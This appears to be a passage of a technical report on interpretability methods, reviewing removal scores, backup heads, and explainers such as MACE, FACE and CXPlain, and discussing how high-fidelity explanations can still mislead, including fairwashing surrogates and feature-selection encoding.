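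The rescaling effect explained at most 4.5% of the compensation that Ahmad and colleagues checked, far below the earlier 30%. The two figures are percentages of different quantities and come from different models and kinds of text, so they don't directly contradict each other. The experiment covered only one main task, and the researchers selected components whose weights linked them to words for truth or falsehood. Their work convincingly explains self-repair in that setting, but doesn't show that the same rule explains the noise in ordinary text.

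Removing components one at a time can find a compensating component that already opposes the answer in the intact model, because its score can be negative. This method misses a backup that is idle until another component is removed, because the backup scores zero.

Gong and colleagues studied what look like idle backups in GPT-2-small, using the earlier task in which the model must choose between Mary and John. Three attention heads do much of the copying of the right name. The right name's logit normally exceeds the wrong name's by 2.57, and removing all three heads changed this gap by only 0.28. Eight backup heads compensated for most of the loss. Removing the three heads and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the single removals.

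Starting from the three main heads, the method ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time. The best method that used only the intact model did so 67% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. The first method's figure fell to about 40% when it started from other groups of three heads whose removal did similar damage, so it relied on someone knowing the three main heads beforehand. Freezing the selected heads at their normal outputs, so that they couldn't respond to the removal, sharply reduced the model's preference for the right name. This is strong evidence that these heads did much of the repair.

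### Two rocks and one bottle

The either model is a case of what philosophers call overdetermination, in which an effect has several causes and each would have been enough on its own. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, applies philosophers' work on overdetermination to neural networks. In the standard example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same time, and each rock would have shattered it alone. The bottle would still have broken if either of them had not thrown, so a theory that counts something as a cause only if the effect would not have happened without it implies that neither rock broke the bottle.

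Backup heads are closer to preemption, as when Suzy's rock breaks a bottle a moment before Billy's would have. Mueller says that removing single components finds the first cause and misses the backup, but this is true only when the backup is incomplete. If Billy's rock is certain to break the bottle, the bottle still breaks without Suzy's, so removing one rock at a time finds neither the cause nor the backup.

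One response is to use a better definition of a cause. Kelly and Chockler use Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's definition, which allows an investigator to hold some other variables at their actual values while changing the suspected cause. In the preemption case, Billy's rock never hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and remove Suzy's rock, the bottle survives, so Suzy's rock was the cause. Freezing the backup heads in GPT-2-small follows the same logic. When the rocks hit simultaneously, the smallest change that saves the bottle is to remove both, so each rock is part of a cause. Halpern counts a part of a cause as a cause.

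Mueller recommends searching over sets of components and testing additions as well as removals. A researcher could add stripes to a photograph without stripes or a mane and see whether "zebra" becomes likely. He argues that missing even a few causes is a problem because a network may store some kinds of concept more redundantly than others. Single removals would then consistently miss the more redundant kinds.

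He also concedes that in 2024 nobody had demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When several components contribute to the same output, their effects usually add up, so each still gets a nonzero score. The either model is therefore an extreme case. Partial redundancy, which makes scores too small but not zero, is probably more common.

### What a zero score means

A removal score of zero shows only that, for this input and this replacement value, the output stays the same when the concept is removed and everything else is left in place. The model may still use the concept. Another concept may supply the same evidence, a later component may replace the missing signal, or the concept may matter only for other inputs. A later component may also cancel the concept's effect, as in a toy model that McGrath and colleagues describe. In that case the concept has no net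 effect on the output, even though part of the network uses it.

Concepts that each score zero when removed alone can still matter together. If a model needs only one of two concepts to make its prediction, each scores zero because the other remains, but removing both loses the whole prediction. One extra run that removes all the zero-scoring concepts together would reveal this. It would miss a concept that only backs up a high-scoring one, because the high-scoring concept stays in place. Finding that backup requires removing the high-scoring concept first and then scoring the rest again.

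Suppose an auditor removes gender from the inputs of a hiring model and no decision changes. The model may still be treating men and women differently if first names reveal gender and it can use either source. The auditor needs to remove both gender and first names, and also to add a gendered name to applications that include neither.

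## Training an explainer to reproduce the model's outputs

Scoring concepts by removal requires many runs of the model and an existing list of concepts. Some researchers instead train a second network, the explainer, to find and score the concepts at the same time. The explainer is post hoc, meaning the model it explains is already trained and stays unchanged. Its training includes an output-matching loss, which penalizes differences between the explainer's outputs and the model's.

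MACE (Model Agnostic Concept Extractor), which Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2020, is one such explainer. It learns each concept's relevance and sends the concepts back through the model.

### The four modules of MACE

MACE explains image classifiers in which convolutional layers, which slide filters across the image, feed into dense layers, where every unit receives every output of the previous layer. Kumar and colleagues attach it between the last convolutional layer and the first dense layer.

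| Module | What it produces | Its own loss |
|---|---|---|
| Map generator | A map of where each concept appears | None |
| Embedding generator | A list of 32 numbers for each concept | Triplet loss |
| Relevance estimator | A relevance for each concept and a probability for the class | Cross-entropy with the model's probability |
| Output generator | An imitation of the model's first dense layer | Squared error, and divergence between outputs |

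The map generator works on the channels $x_1, \dots, x_D$ of the last convolutional layer. For concept $j$ of class $k$, it adds the channels together with learned weights and sets negative values to zero:

$$c_{jk} = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_d \theta_{jk,d}\, x_d\Big)$$

This map is enlarged to the size of the photograph to show a person which region to look at. Each class has its own concepts, so ten classes with ten concepts per class need 100 sets of weights in total.

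A map of a fox's ears changes when the fox moves across the picture, but the concept is still "ears". The embedding generator therefore turns each map into a list of numbers, the embedding, that should stay roughly the same wherever the ears are. It is a small dense network, and each class has its own. Its triplet loss compares an embedding $e^a$ with one for the same concept in another photograph, $e^p$, and one for a different concept, $e^n$:

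$$\big[\lVert e^a - e^p\rVert^2 - \lVert e^a - e^n\rVert^2 + 1\big]_+$$

The bracket with the plus sign turns negative values into zero, so the penalty disappears once the different concept is further away by a margin of 1. Kumar and colleagues scale the embeddings to length one and chose this margin to make different concepts perpendicular, but the formula doesn't require this. Perpendicular vectors of length one have a squared distance of 2. If the embeddings of the same concept coincide, the penalty is already zero at a squared distance of 1, which is an angle of 60 degrees, so different concepts can still overlap quite a lot.

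The relevance estimator multiplies each embedding by a list of learned weights, adds up the results for the class, and converts the total into a probability with the sigmoid function $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$:

$$r_{jk} = \theta_{jk} \cdot e_{jk}, \qquad q_k = \sigma\Big(\sum_j r_{jk}\Big)$$

Here $r_{jk}$ is the learned relevance of concept $j$ for class $k$. Training pushes $q_k$ towards the probability $f_k$ that the model gives the class.

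The output generator takes the embeddings along another route. A single dense layer converts them into $\tilde z$, an imitation of the numbers $z$ that the model's own first dense layer produces. The rest of the model then runs on $\tilde z$. Two losses compare the imitation with the original:

$$\mathcal{L}^D = \lVert z - \tilde z\rVert^2, \qquad \mathcal{L}^O = \text{KL}\big(f(\tilde z)\,\|\,f(z)\big)$$

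KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Kumar and colleagues include it because $\tilde z$ can be close to $z$ and still lead the model to a different answer. They include the squared error so that the explainer imitates the model's internals as well as its output. Training minimises the unweighted sum of all these losses.

### What a learned relevance measures

The sigmoid is the inverse of the log-odds, so the relevances for a class add up to the log-odds of $q_k$:

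$$\sum_j r_{jk} = \ln\frac{q_k}{1-q_k}$$

In an invented example, a photograph of a fox has relevances of 1.5 for the ears, 1.0 for the muzzle, 0.8 for the background and −0.3 for the legs. These sum to log-odds of 3, which gives a fox probability of 0.953. Setting the ears' embedding to zero leaves log-odds of 1.5 and a probability of 0.818. The drop in log-odds, 1.5, equals the relevance of the ears.

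A learned relevance is therefore a removal score on the log-odds scale, with zero as the replacement value. But it describes the surrogate, the small sum-and-sigmoid unit that imitates the model's probability for one class. The surrogate only adds relevances together, so removing the ears always lowers its log-odds by 1.5, whatever else is in the picture. The model may use ears only when no muzzle is visible, in which case its own removal score for the ears in this photograph would be zero.

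MACE's wolf surrogate also receives only the wolf concepts, while softmax makes the model's wolf probability depend on the scores of every class. In the earlier example, pointed ears lowered the wolf probability because they supported fox. The surrogate can represent that effect only by giving one of the wolf concepts a negative relevance.

Learned relevance may have an advantage for concepts that are missing from the image, which always have a removal score of zero. In MACE, an absent concept gives a map of zeros, but a dense network with constant offsets can turn that map into a nonzero embedding. Missing ears, for example, could then have a negative relevance for fox. That relevance would still describe the surrogate, and checking it in the model would require adding ears to a photograph.

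The output generator doesn't fix this, because its weights and the relevance weights are in separate layers that share only the embeddings. Replacing every relevance weight with a random number after training would leave $\mathcal{L}^D$ and $\mathcal{L}^O$ unchanged. These two losses can improve the concepts, but they don't directly limit how wrong the relevances are.

The relevance weights depend on the match between $q_k$ and $f_k$, and the 2020 preprint prints only half of the usual loss for that match:

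$$-f_k \ln q_k$$

The usual binary cross-entropy has a second half:

$$-f_k \ln q_k - (1-f_k)\ln(1-q_k)$$

Minimising the printed loss, which omits the second half, would push the surrogate's probability for every class towards 1. If the model gives fox a probability of 0.1, the printed loss is 0.23 when the surrogate also gives 0.1, but only 0.01 when the surrogate gives 0.9. With both halves, the losses are 0.33 and 2.08, and the loss is lowest at $q_k = f_k$. Kumar and colleagues report mostly negative relevances for wrong classes, so they probably trained with both halves and shortened the formula in the paper. They published a journal version in 2021.

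### How well MACE did

Kumar and colleagues trained MACE on a VGG16 network that recognised ten kinds of animal, with about 400 photographs of each and ten concepts per class. For one photograph of a wolf, the network's second choice was fox, and only one fox concept, the legs, had positive relevance. Across the test images, concepts from the true class had much higher average relevance than concepts from other classes.

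This is a good sign that the surrogates imitate the network, but any other result would be surprising. If the network gives fox a probability of 0.01, the log-odds are −4.6. A surrogate that matches this has to give its ten fox concepts an average relevance of −0.46, whether or not those concepts lowered the network's fox probability.

Sometimes a concept from the wrong class responds to an image. In a photograph of a horse, the "ears and eyes" concept for German shepherd responded to bulges at the front and back of the horse's body, which Kumar and colleagues think look like ears because of their colour. In a photograph of a zebra, the stripes concept for tiger responded to the zebra's stripes. These responses plausibly explain why the network gave German shepherd and tiger some probability. One could test these explanations by covering the bulges or the stripes and checking whether the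 probability of the corresponding class falls.

Some of the learned concepts made no sense to people, so Kumar and colleagues removed any concept that met one of these conditions:

- fewer than 5% of the images of its own class gave it a positive relevance;
- more than half of all test images gave it a positive relevance;
- of the ten images that gave it the highest relevance, more than five came from other classes;
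- on average, its map covered 95% of the image.

They then trained the remaining explainer further. The rules make the explanations easier to read but bias them. The 5% rule discards concepts that nearly always count against their own class, and the rule about half of all images discards evidence that many classes share, even if the network relies on it. In a separate experiment on photographs of places, only two or three useful concepts per class remained.

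To test faithfulness, Kumar and colleagues covered the regions that the concept maps marked and measured how much the class probability fell. Covering the ears alone made no significant difference, which they attribute to the network compensating with other concepts, so they covered the regions of all the concepts at once. This lowered the probability more than covering the regions from Grad-CAM and other heatmap methods, or from randomly combined activation maps. The result held at every threshold they tried for deciding which parts of a map to cover.

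So the maps do find regions that the network needs. But the test doesn't use the relevances, and they need a separate check because, as the result for the ears shows, a concept can have a positive relevance in the surrogate even though covering it barely affects the network. Kumar and colleagues also trained versions of MACE without $\mathcal{L}^D$ or without $\mathcal{L}^O$ and report that leaving out either loss significantly changed the drop in probability. That supports using both losses to find the concepts, but it doesn't test the relevances either.

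They also asked people which of five explanations best helped them understand the classifier's prediction. Each person saw ten photographs and two repeats, and the researchers discarded the responses of anyone who answered the repeats inconsistently. The other 41 people cast 410 votes:

| Method | Share of votes |
|---|---|
| MACE | 48.29% |
| Excitation Backpropagation | 40.73% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 9.51% |
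| Grad-CAM | 1.21% |
| VisCNN | 0.24% |

MACE won by 31 votes, a modest lead given that each person voted ten times. Such votes measure plausibility, since the voters could not know what the network's output depended on.

### PACE

Two of MACE's designers and a colleague describe another post hoc explainer in *PACE* (Kamakshi, Gupta and Krishnan, 2021). It finds image regions relevant to a prediction without labelled concepts. They say it "tightly integrates" faithfulness to the model. They tested it on two kinds of image network trained on animals and on birds, and people found more than 72% of the concepts interpretable. Like the votes for MACE, that figure measures plausibility.

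According to Gupta and Narayanan, PACE first compresses the network's features, then uses an autoencoder to turn them into concepts and back again. It decides whether a concept is present by comparing the concept's vector with an embedding of the image. Each class needs its own autoencoder, which is manageable for ten animals but would require 1,000 autoencoders for the full set of ImageNet classes.

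### FACE

Factorisation can also include an output-matching loss. Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025), in *FACE*, presented at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, add one to non-negative factorisation. With $A$ for the activations, $S$ for the coefficients and $P$ for the directions, they solve

$$\min_{S \ge 0,\; P \ge 0}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert A - SP\rVert^2 + \lambda\, \text{KL}\big(h(A)\,\|\,h(SP)\big)$$

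$h$ gives class probabilities, and $\lambda$ sets the weight on matching the outputs relative to rebuilding the activations. The usual fast update rules for factorisation don't work with the output-matching term, so Bhusal and colleagues alternate small gradient descent steps on $S$ and $P$, and set any entry that becomes negative to zero.

The extra term is included because a small error in the activations can change the prediction a lot. Suppose a reconstruction misses a detail of size 0.1, and the head gives that detail a weight of 30 in favour of wolf over fox. The wolf logit minus the fox logit then falls by 3. If that difference was 2 and these are the only classes, the wolf probability drops from 0.88 to 0.27.

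This happens in real networks. Bhusal and colleagues took photographs that a ResNet-34 network classified correctly and ran the network's head on reconstructions of their activations. With CRAFT, which isn't trained to match outputs, only 40% of the "train" photographs kept the right label. With FACE, all the photographs did, in this class and every other class compared. Checking only the label can also miss changes in the output. For the dog breed English springer, the older methods kept the right label but shifted the other probabilities considerably.

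Once FACE has found the concepts, it scores them with Sobol indices, as CRAFT does, rather than learning their relevances. The output-matching loss therefore affects which concepts FACE finds, and the model's own head determines their scores.

Those concepts can be quite different from CRAFT's. For photographs of rabbits, CRAFT's top concept was the head and FACE's was the fur on the body. For the class "gray hair", CRAFT highlighted the hair, while FACE highlighted facial features. Bhusal and colleagues conclude that the network relies on the face. The disagreement between the two methods doesn't show which is right, though an explanation that surprises people may well be. Covering the hair and the face separately would be a more direct check.

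### The bound from Pinsker's inequality

Bhusal and colleagues support their method with a mathematical limit on how far the reconstruction can change the prediction. If $p$ is the model's original list of class probabilities and $q$ is the list from the reconstructed activations, the divergence between them is

$$\text{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_k p_k \ln\frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

Pinsker's inequality says that the total of all the differences can't exceed a limit that depends only on this divergence:

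$$\sum_k |p_k - q_k| \le \sqrt{2\,\text{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}$$

Both lists add up to 1, so whatever probability one class gains, the others lose. The difference for any single class is therefore at most half the total:

$$|p_k - q_k| \le \sqrt{\text{KL}(p\,\|\,q)/2}$$

A divergence of 0.02 nats (the unit when the logarithm is natural) limits the gap in any class probability to $\sqrt{0.01} = 0.10$. Evenly balanced predictions can nearly reach this limit. With two classes, for example, a change from 0.50 to 0.60 has a divergence of 0.0204. The limit is loose for confident predictions, since a divergence of 0.02 allows a probability of 0.99 to fall only to about 0.956.

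The same calculation turns the divergences that Bhusal and colleagues measured for ResNet-34 on three sets of photographs into limits on the average gap. The deletion score is high when the network's accuracy falls quickly as they remove the top-ranked concepts one by one.

| Photographs | Divergence: CRAFT | Divergence: FACE | Limit on gap: CRAFT | Limit on gap: FACE | Deletion score: CRAFT | Deletion score: FACE |
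|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.240 | 0.220 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.752 | 0.891 |
| COCO | 0.600 | 0.458 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.691 | 0.894 |
| CelebA | 0.110 | 0.021 | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.604 | 0.635 |

The limit is useful for the CelebA portraits, where the network chooses between only four classes. For ImageNet, it is hardly better than CRAFT's and would allow a probability of 0.90 to become 0.57. The real gaps may be much smaller, but we can't conclude that from the inequality.

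The limits are also averages. A mean divergence of 0.021 could come from 49 images with perfect reconstructions and one image with a divergence of 1.05, whose limit would be 0.72. Anyone relying on the explanation of a particular photograph should calculate the divergence for that photograph.

The inequality converts a measured divergence into a limit on the difference between two sets of outputs, which this report calls a lack of fidelity. This is narrower than Bhusal and colleagues' claim, in their conference slides, that FACE "guarantees faithfulness". The inequality applies equally well to CRAFT or any other method. FACE's training tends to make the divergence smaller, but nobody knows how small until they measure it.

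The deletion scores are better evidence for FACE because they come from removing concepts in the network's activations. FACE beat CRAFT on all three sets of photographs and on a second network, MobileNetV2. It also did better when the researchers started with blank activations and put the top concepts back.

It is less clear that closer output matching caused the improvement. For ResNet-34, the divergence on ImageNet hardly changed, but the deletion score rose by 0.139. On CelebA, the divergence fell by four fifths, but the deletion score rose by only 0.031. Bhusal and colleagues suggest that a network with four classes relies on fewer features, so removing concepts disrupts it less. On MobileNetV2, however, large falls in divergence on ImageNet and COCO came with large rises in the deletion score. FACE also concentrates importance in fewer concepts than CRAFT, which may by itself make accuracy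 fall sooner when the top concepts are removed.

Increasing $\lambda$, the weight on output matching, improved the scores only up to a limit, which varied by dataset. On ImageNet and COCO, even a $\lambda$ of $10^{-5}$ clearly improved the deletion and insertion scores, but values above about 1,000 made them fall sharply. Bhusal and colleagues think that matching hundreds of class probabilities becomes too hard for the optimisation and that the reconstruction gets worse. On CelebA the scores kept improving up to about $10^5$. A user therefore has to tune $\lambda$ for each dataset. Bhusal and colleagues haven't tested whether people understand the resulting concepts, and FACE currently works only for convolutional networks.

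### Training on the effects of removal

An explainer can reproduce a model's outputs using concepts that only correlate with the real causes. Zhao and colleagues designed HI-Concept, published in 2024, to avoid this for language models. It learns concepts from a hidden layer, with a training objective that rewards them for preserving the prediction and for changing the output substantially when removed. For example, a concept for "mentions an actor" might often accompany positive film reviews. If removing it leaves the prediction unchanged, the objective favors another concept, such as praise.

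The reward brings training closer to what a removal score measures, but it also has the same problems as removal. The explainer could learn to favour concepts that seem important only because removing them puts the model in an unusual internal state. A concept with a perfect substitute gets no credit if training removes only one of the two. Because training selects concepts for their large effects, the large effects of the concepts the explainer lists are partly a result of the method.

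Schwab and Karlen (2019), in *CXPlain*, go a step further and train the explainer to predict removal scores directly. Their method deals with features of the input, such as regions of an image, but the idea applies to concepts just as well. For every training input, they remove each feature in turn and record how much the model's error grows. They convert the increases into shares:

$$w_i = \frac{\text{error without feature } i - \text{error with all features}}{\text{sum of these increases over all features}}$$

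Suppose the error is 0.2 for the full photograph, 0.8 without the coat, 0.4 without the snow and 0.2 without the ears. The increases are then 0.6, 0.2 and 0, and dividing each by their total gives shares of 0.75, 0.25 and 0. The explainer learns to predict these shares from the photograph alone, using a divergence loss.

A trained explainer can explain a new photograph quickly, in a single run, because the removals happen once, before training. Schwab and Karlen also train several explainers on resampled data, and the spread of their predictions indicates how uncertain each score is.

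CXPlain thus matches the effects of removing features, whereas MACE and FACE match the model's outputs. A perfect CXPlain explainer would reproduce the model's removal scores and not only its probabilities, as a perfect MACE surrogate would, but it would also reproduce any scores that are misleading. For instance, if either of two features is enough for the prediction, the explainer learns to give each a share of zero. It is also unclear how a share should represent a feature whose removal makes the model more accurate.

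### The case for built-in faithfulness

The simplest argument for matching outputs is that an explainer that fails to match them must have missed something. If the network classifies a train as something else when given the reconstructed activations, the concepts have lost information it needs to recognise trains, however plausible they seem. *TraNCE* criticises existing concept methods for judging their overall faithfulness by fidelity alone, but a method without fidelity would be worse.

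The argument is much stronger when the explainer uses parts of the model itself. FACE and MACE's output generator do this, but the colour surrogate didn't. Once the concepts rejoin the network, the model's own layers do all the remaining calculations, which leaves far less room for the explainer to produce its outputs by a different mechanism.

Matching outputs also helps to choose between sets of concepts that rebuild the activations about equally well. In photographs of zebras, the background may vary more than anything else, so an ordinary factorisation will use several of its concepts for grass, sand and trees. If the head largely ignores the background, errors there barely affect the output, so an output-matching loss favours concepts that represent the stripes accurately, even if they represent the trees poorly. Bhusal and colleagues point out that finding meaningful concepts without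 labels has no single correct answer without a further assumption, and here the assumption comes from the model being explained. *A Framework for Learning Ante-hoc Explainable Models via Concepts* uses a similar penalty when training a classifier and its concepts together.

If the head is linear, the remainder cancels, so a logit removal score for a FACE concept is also exactly right for the original network, provided that the direction really represents the concept. This is true of any factorisation, but the output-matching loss adds some assurance that the concepts together capture the information the head uses.

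This is a good reason to prefer FACE's concepts to ones that change the prediction when they replace the activations. However, quite different sets of concepts might match the outputs equally well. The argument also supports MACE's concepts more than its relevances, which come from separate surrogates and never pass through the model's upper layers.

A MACE user could score a concept by setting its embedding to zero, letting the output generator produce a new $\tilde z$, running the rest of the network on it, and subtracting the new class probability from the original one. This would take one extra run per concept. The user would also have to check for duplicates. The concepts for fox and German shepherd may both include the same pair of ears, and zeroing one concept would leave the ears in the other.

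## Whether matching outputs makes an explanation faithful

Two models can give the same output for every photograph in a dataset while depending on different features. Suppose a network records stripes as $a$ and a mane as $b$, with 1 for present and 0 for absent, and calculates the probability of "zebra" from the stripes alone. A surrogate calculates it from the mane alone:

$$f = \sigma(4a - 2), \qquad g = \sigma(4b - 2)$$

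Every animal in the data has both features or neither, so $a = b$ throughout and the surrogate's fidelity is perfect. The two models disagree when a researcher removes only one feature.

| Photograph | Model | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Stripes and mane | 0.881 | 0.881 |
| Neither | 0.119 | 0.119 |
| Stripes removed | 0.119 | 0.881 |
| Mane removed | 0.881 | 0.119 |

The removal score of stripes is 0.762 in the model and 0 in the surrogate. The scores for the mane are reversed, so the surrogate is wrong about both concepts.

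More photographs wouldn't help unless some of them showed one feature without the other, as a photograph of a horse would. Until then, every surrogate of the following form fits perfectly, whatever the value of $w$:

$$\sigma\big(4(wa + (1-w)b) - 2\big)$$

At $w = 1/2$, each feature scores 0.381. At $w = 3$, removing the mane raises the probability to almost 1, so the mane appears to count against "zebra". Matching the outputs therefore doesn't even determine the sign of a score.

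Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, use the same construction to prove that an explanation with perfect fidelity can mislead. Their model gives a positive answer when a certain number is at least zero, and their explanation applies the same test to an exact copy of that number. Exact copies are rare in real data, but near copies can be enough. They also prove that an explanation can omit a forbidden feature and keep high fidelity if the permitted features nearly determine the forbidden one and simple rules can capture the relationship.

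### A bound on the outputs

The limit that Bhusal and colleagues derive for FACE concerns the outputs for intact photographs. A removal score also depends on the output for an altered one. If $x$ is the original input and $x'$ is the same input without the concept, the model's score minus the surrogate's is

$$[f(x) - f(x')] - [g(x) - g(x')] = [f(x) - g(x)] - [f(x') - g(x')]$$

Matching outputs keeps the first bracket on the right-hand side small but doesn't limit the size of the second. In the zebra example, the first bracket is zero and the second is −0.762.

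We can get a weaker guarantee if inputs like $x'$ sometimes occur in the data. Suppose the outputs differ by 0.01 on average, and one input in ten resembles $x'$. The average difference on those inputs can't exceed 0.01 / 0.1 = 0.1. If only one input in a thousand resembles $x'$, the limit is 10, which is useless because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1.

### Surrogates that hide a protected attribute

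Someone can also pick a misleading surrogate on purpose. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, imagine a company that has an unfair model and answers complaints by showing people a simple surrogate that looks fairer. Their program, LaundryML, searches for such surrogates among rule lists, which are chains of if-then rules. It minimises

$$(1-\beta)\,\text{disagreement} + \beta\,\text{unfairness} + \lambda K$$

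where $K$ is the number of rules, and $\beta$ and $\lambda$ set the weight on fairness and on brevity. Unfairness is the gap between two groups in the share of people who get the favourable answer.

Aïvodji and colleagues tried it on a model that used US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. The model's unfairness between men and women was 0.13 among the people who were owed an explanation. They chose the surrogate with the highest fidelity among those with at most half that unfairness. It agreed with the model on 90.8% of people and had an unfairness of 0.058. An auditing tool ranked gender second in importance for the model and last for the surrogate. For a model that predicted reoffending, the chosen surrogate had an unfairness between racial groups of 0.080, compared with the model's 0.17, but its fidelity was only 74.8%.

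These surrogates look fairer only because they sometimes disagree with the model. Unfairness in this sense depends only on each person's group and answer, so a surrogate with perfect fidelity would be exactly as unfair as the model. The disagreements must also affect men and women differently, or the gap wouldn't shrink. An auditor with access to the model's answers could look for that pattern.

Deception is easier when answering a single complaint, because the surrogate only has to agree with the model about one person. With the strongest fairness penalty, LaundryML found a surrogate for each of 2,634 women whom the census model had turned down. Each surrogate gave the woman the same answer as the model and had zero unfairness among the tenth of the group most similar to her.

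Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues later found, in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021), that such surrogates also work for people outside the group they were built for, and even for other models. They suggest measuring the range of unfairness among all high-fidelity surrogates. This is a sensible check, because if equally accurate surrogates range from fair to unfair, showing an auditor one of them proves very little.

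Lakkaraju and Bastani hid the use of race and gender rather than a gap in outcomes, and reached much higher fidelity. They asked 47 law students which features a model advising on bail should and shouldn't use, then built one from readable rules and trained it on the records of about 32,000 defendants. It used race and gender, which the students most wanted to exclude, and ignored previous jail terms and missed court dates, which they most wanted to include.

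Forty-one of the students then saw either the model's own rules or one of three explanations and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation with race, gender, jail terms and missed court dates | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation with none of these | 97.3% | 70% |
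| Explanation with jail terms and missed court dates only | 98.2% | 88% |

Each row had only about ten students, but trust varied greatly between rows while fidelity barely changed. The students had also read a warning that the explanations described correlations, not causes. Six others explored several explanations interactively, and only one trusted the model.

Lakkaraju and Bastani designed the misleading explanations deliberately. But an explainer trained only for fidelity could arrive at similar rules by accident, since the explanations that mention race have nearly the same fidelity as those that don't.

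### Hiding the answer in the choice of features

Other explainers pick out a few important features. In a common design, a selector network reads the whole input and decides which features to keep, and a predictor network sees only those features. Training rewards both networks when the predictor is right. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) found that the two networks can develop a code, in which the selector signals the answer to the predictor through its choice of features.

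On images of handwritten digits, an explainer named L2X kept one pixel out of 784, and its predictor still identified 96.0% of the digits. One pixel can't contain that much information about a digit's shape. The selector, which had access to the full image, encoded the digit in the position of the pixel it kept. For instance, if it always keeps the top-left pixel for a 7, the predictor can learn to output 7 whenever that pixel is kept.

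Jethani and colleagues prove that the training objective favours such codes. When the input fully determines the class and has at least as many features as there are classes, the best solution never keeps more than one feature per input. These explainers learned from the true labels, but the code would work just as well if they learned from another model's predictions.

To expose the code, they train a separate evaluator, EVAL-X, on images in which they delete each pixel with probability one half. EVAL-X isn't trained on the selector's choices, so it can't learn what they mean.

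| Explainer | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy with EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

With ten digits, 11.4% is close to chance. REAL-X, their own remedy, trains the predictor on random selections so that it can't learn the selector's code. ROAR, an earlier test that removes features and retrains the network, wouldn't detect the problem, because the retrained network could learn the code too.

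The same kind of training can produce explanations that omit a feature that determines which other features matter. In patients with chest pain, a blood test for troponin may determine whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray is more useful for predicting survival. The selector can use the troponin result to choose between the two, then leave troponin out of the explanation. On artificial data where one feature acts as a switch in this way, L2X selected the switch in 24–62% of cases and INVASE in 38–47%, depending on the dataset. REAL-X always selected it.

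Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, give a general definition of encoding. An explanation encodes the prediction if knowing which features it selected helps to predict the label even when those features' values are already known. They also found encoding in explanations that a language model generated.

Passing EVAL-X doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes a way to explain a model's labels for film reviews by selecting words associated with each label, using nothing from the model except the label itself. With ten words per review, EVAL-X reached 83.7% accuracy, high enough that the explanations would not be detected as encoding. EVAL-X measures how well the selected features predict the label, so it has the same weakness as conditional removal.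 In the zebra data, an explanation that selected the mane would get a perfect score.

An explainer can also hide information in numbers. Jethani and colleagues warn that if a network produces the weights of a new linear explanation for each input, those weights can encode the prediction. MACE's relevances may have a similar fault, because a network calculates new ones for each image and only their sum has to match the model's log-odds. The network could count evidence from a fox's muzzle towards the relevance of the ears, much as concept leakage lets a concept's value carry information that its name doesn't suggest.

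Explanations in ordinary language can contain false claims that don't lower their scores. A natural-language autoencoder describes a hidden activation in words and then tries to rebuild the activation from the description. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) points out that scoring the description by the reconstruction misses individual false claims. If reversing a claim wouldn't change the rebuilt activation, the score doesn't reward the explainer for getting that claim right.

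### Directions that work through a dormant pathway

Some methods look for a concept's direction by training it to control the output. They take the activations for one input, replace the part along the direction with the corresponding part from another input, and adjust the direction until the output changes as desired. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that the replacement can succeed by activating a pathway that the network doesn't normally use.

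The misleading direction has two perpendicular parts:

$$v = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\,(v_{\text{disconnected}} + v_{\text{dormant}})$$

The disconnected part varies with the concept but can't affect the output, while the dormant part can affect the output but hardly varies between the inputs. The intervention moves both parts together, so the difference along the disconnected part also pushes the dormant part away from its usual value, which changes the output.

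A small addition to the zebra network shows how. Let the network now calculate $\sigma(4a - 2 + 8d)$, where $d$ is zero for every photograph in the data. The mane, $b$, still has no effect. A photograph with stripes and a mane has $a = 1$, $b = 1$ and $d = 0$. Projecting out the direction that combines $b$ and $d$ equally leaves $b = 1/2$ and $d = -1/2$, so the output is

$$\sigma(4 - 2 - 4) = \sigma(-2) = 0.119$$

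This is exactly the output for a photograph without stripes, although the stripes are still there. The direction gets a removal score of 0.762, while $b$ and $d$ each score zero when removed separately.

Makelov and colleagues found a direction like this in an MLP layer of a language model doing the task about Mary and John. The trained direction seemed to encode the positions of the names, although earlier work had found that the layer contributed very little to the task. They also found such directions when studying how models recall facts, which may explain why researchers can edit a fact by changing a layer that doesn't seem to store it. MLP layers are especially vulnerable because many directions in their activations don't affect the next calculation.

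They don't reject the method altogether. In the model's main stream of activations, they found a direction for the same name positions and confirmed its role with further experiments on the network's mechanism. They advise asking for this kind of evidence as well as a change in the output.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues object in a 2024 reply that the definition of an illusion is too broad because it also covers explanations most people would find intuitive and desirable. They attribute the cases found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and tested the directions.

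Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a real representation. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge an equivalent description in which a layer carries the concept in two places whose effects normally cancel out. On that description, the direction corresponds to a real representation. They think it's implausible that so many MLP layers would contain such pairs. But even if they are wrong, the change in output doesn't show that the network normally uses that direction to make its prediction.

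### What can be said for output matching

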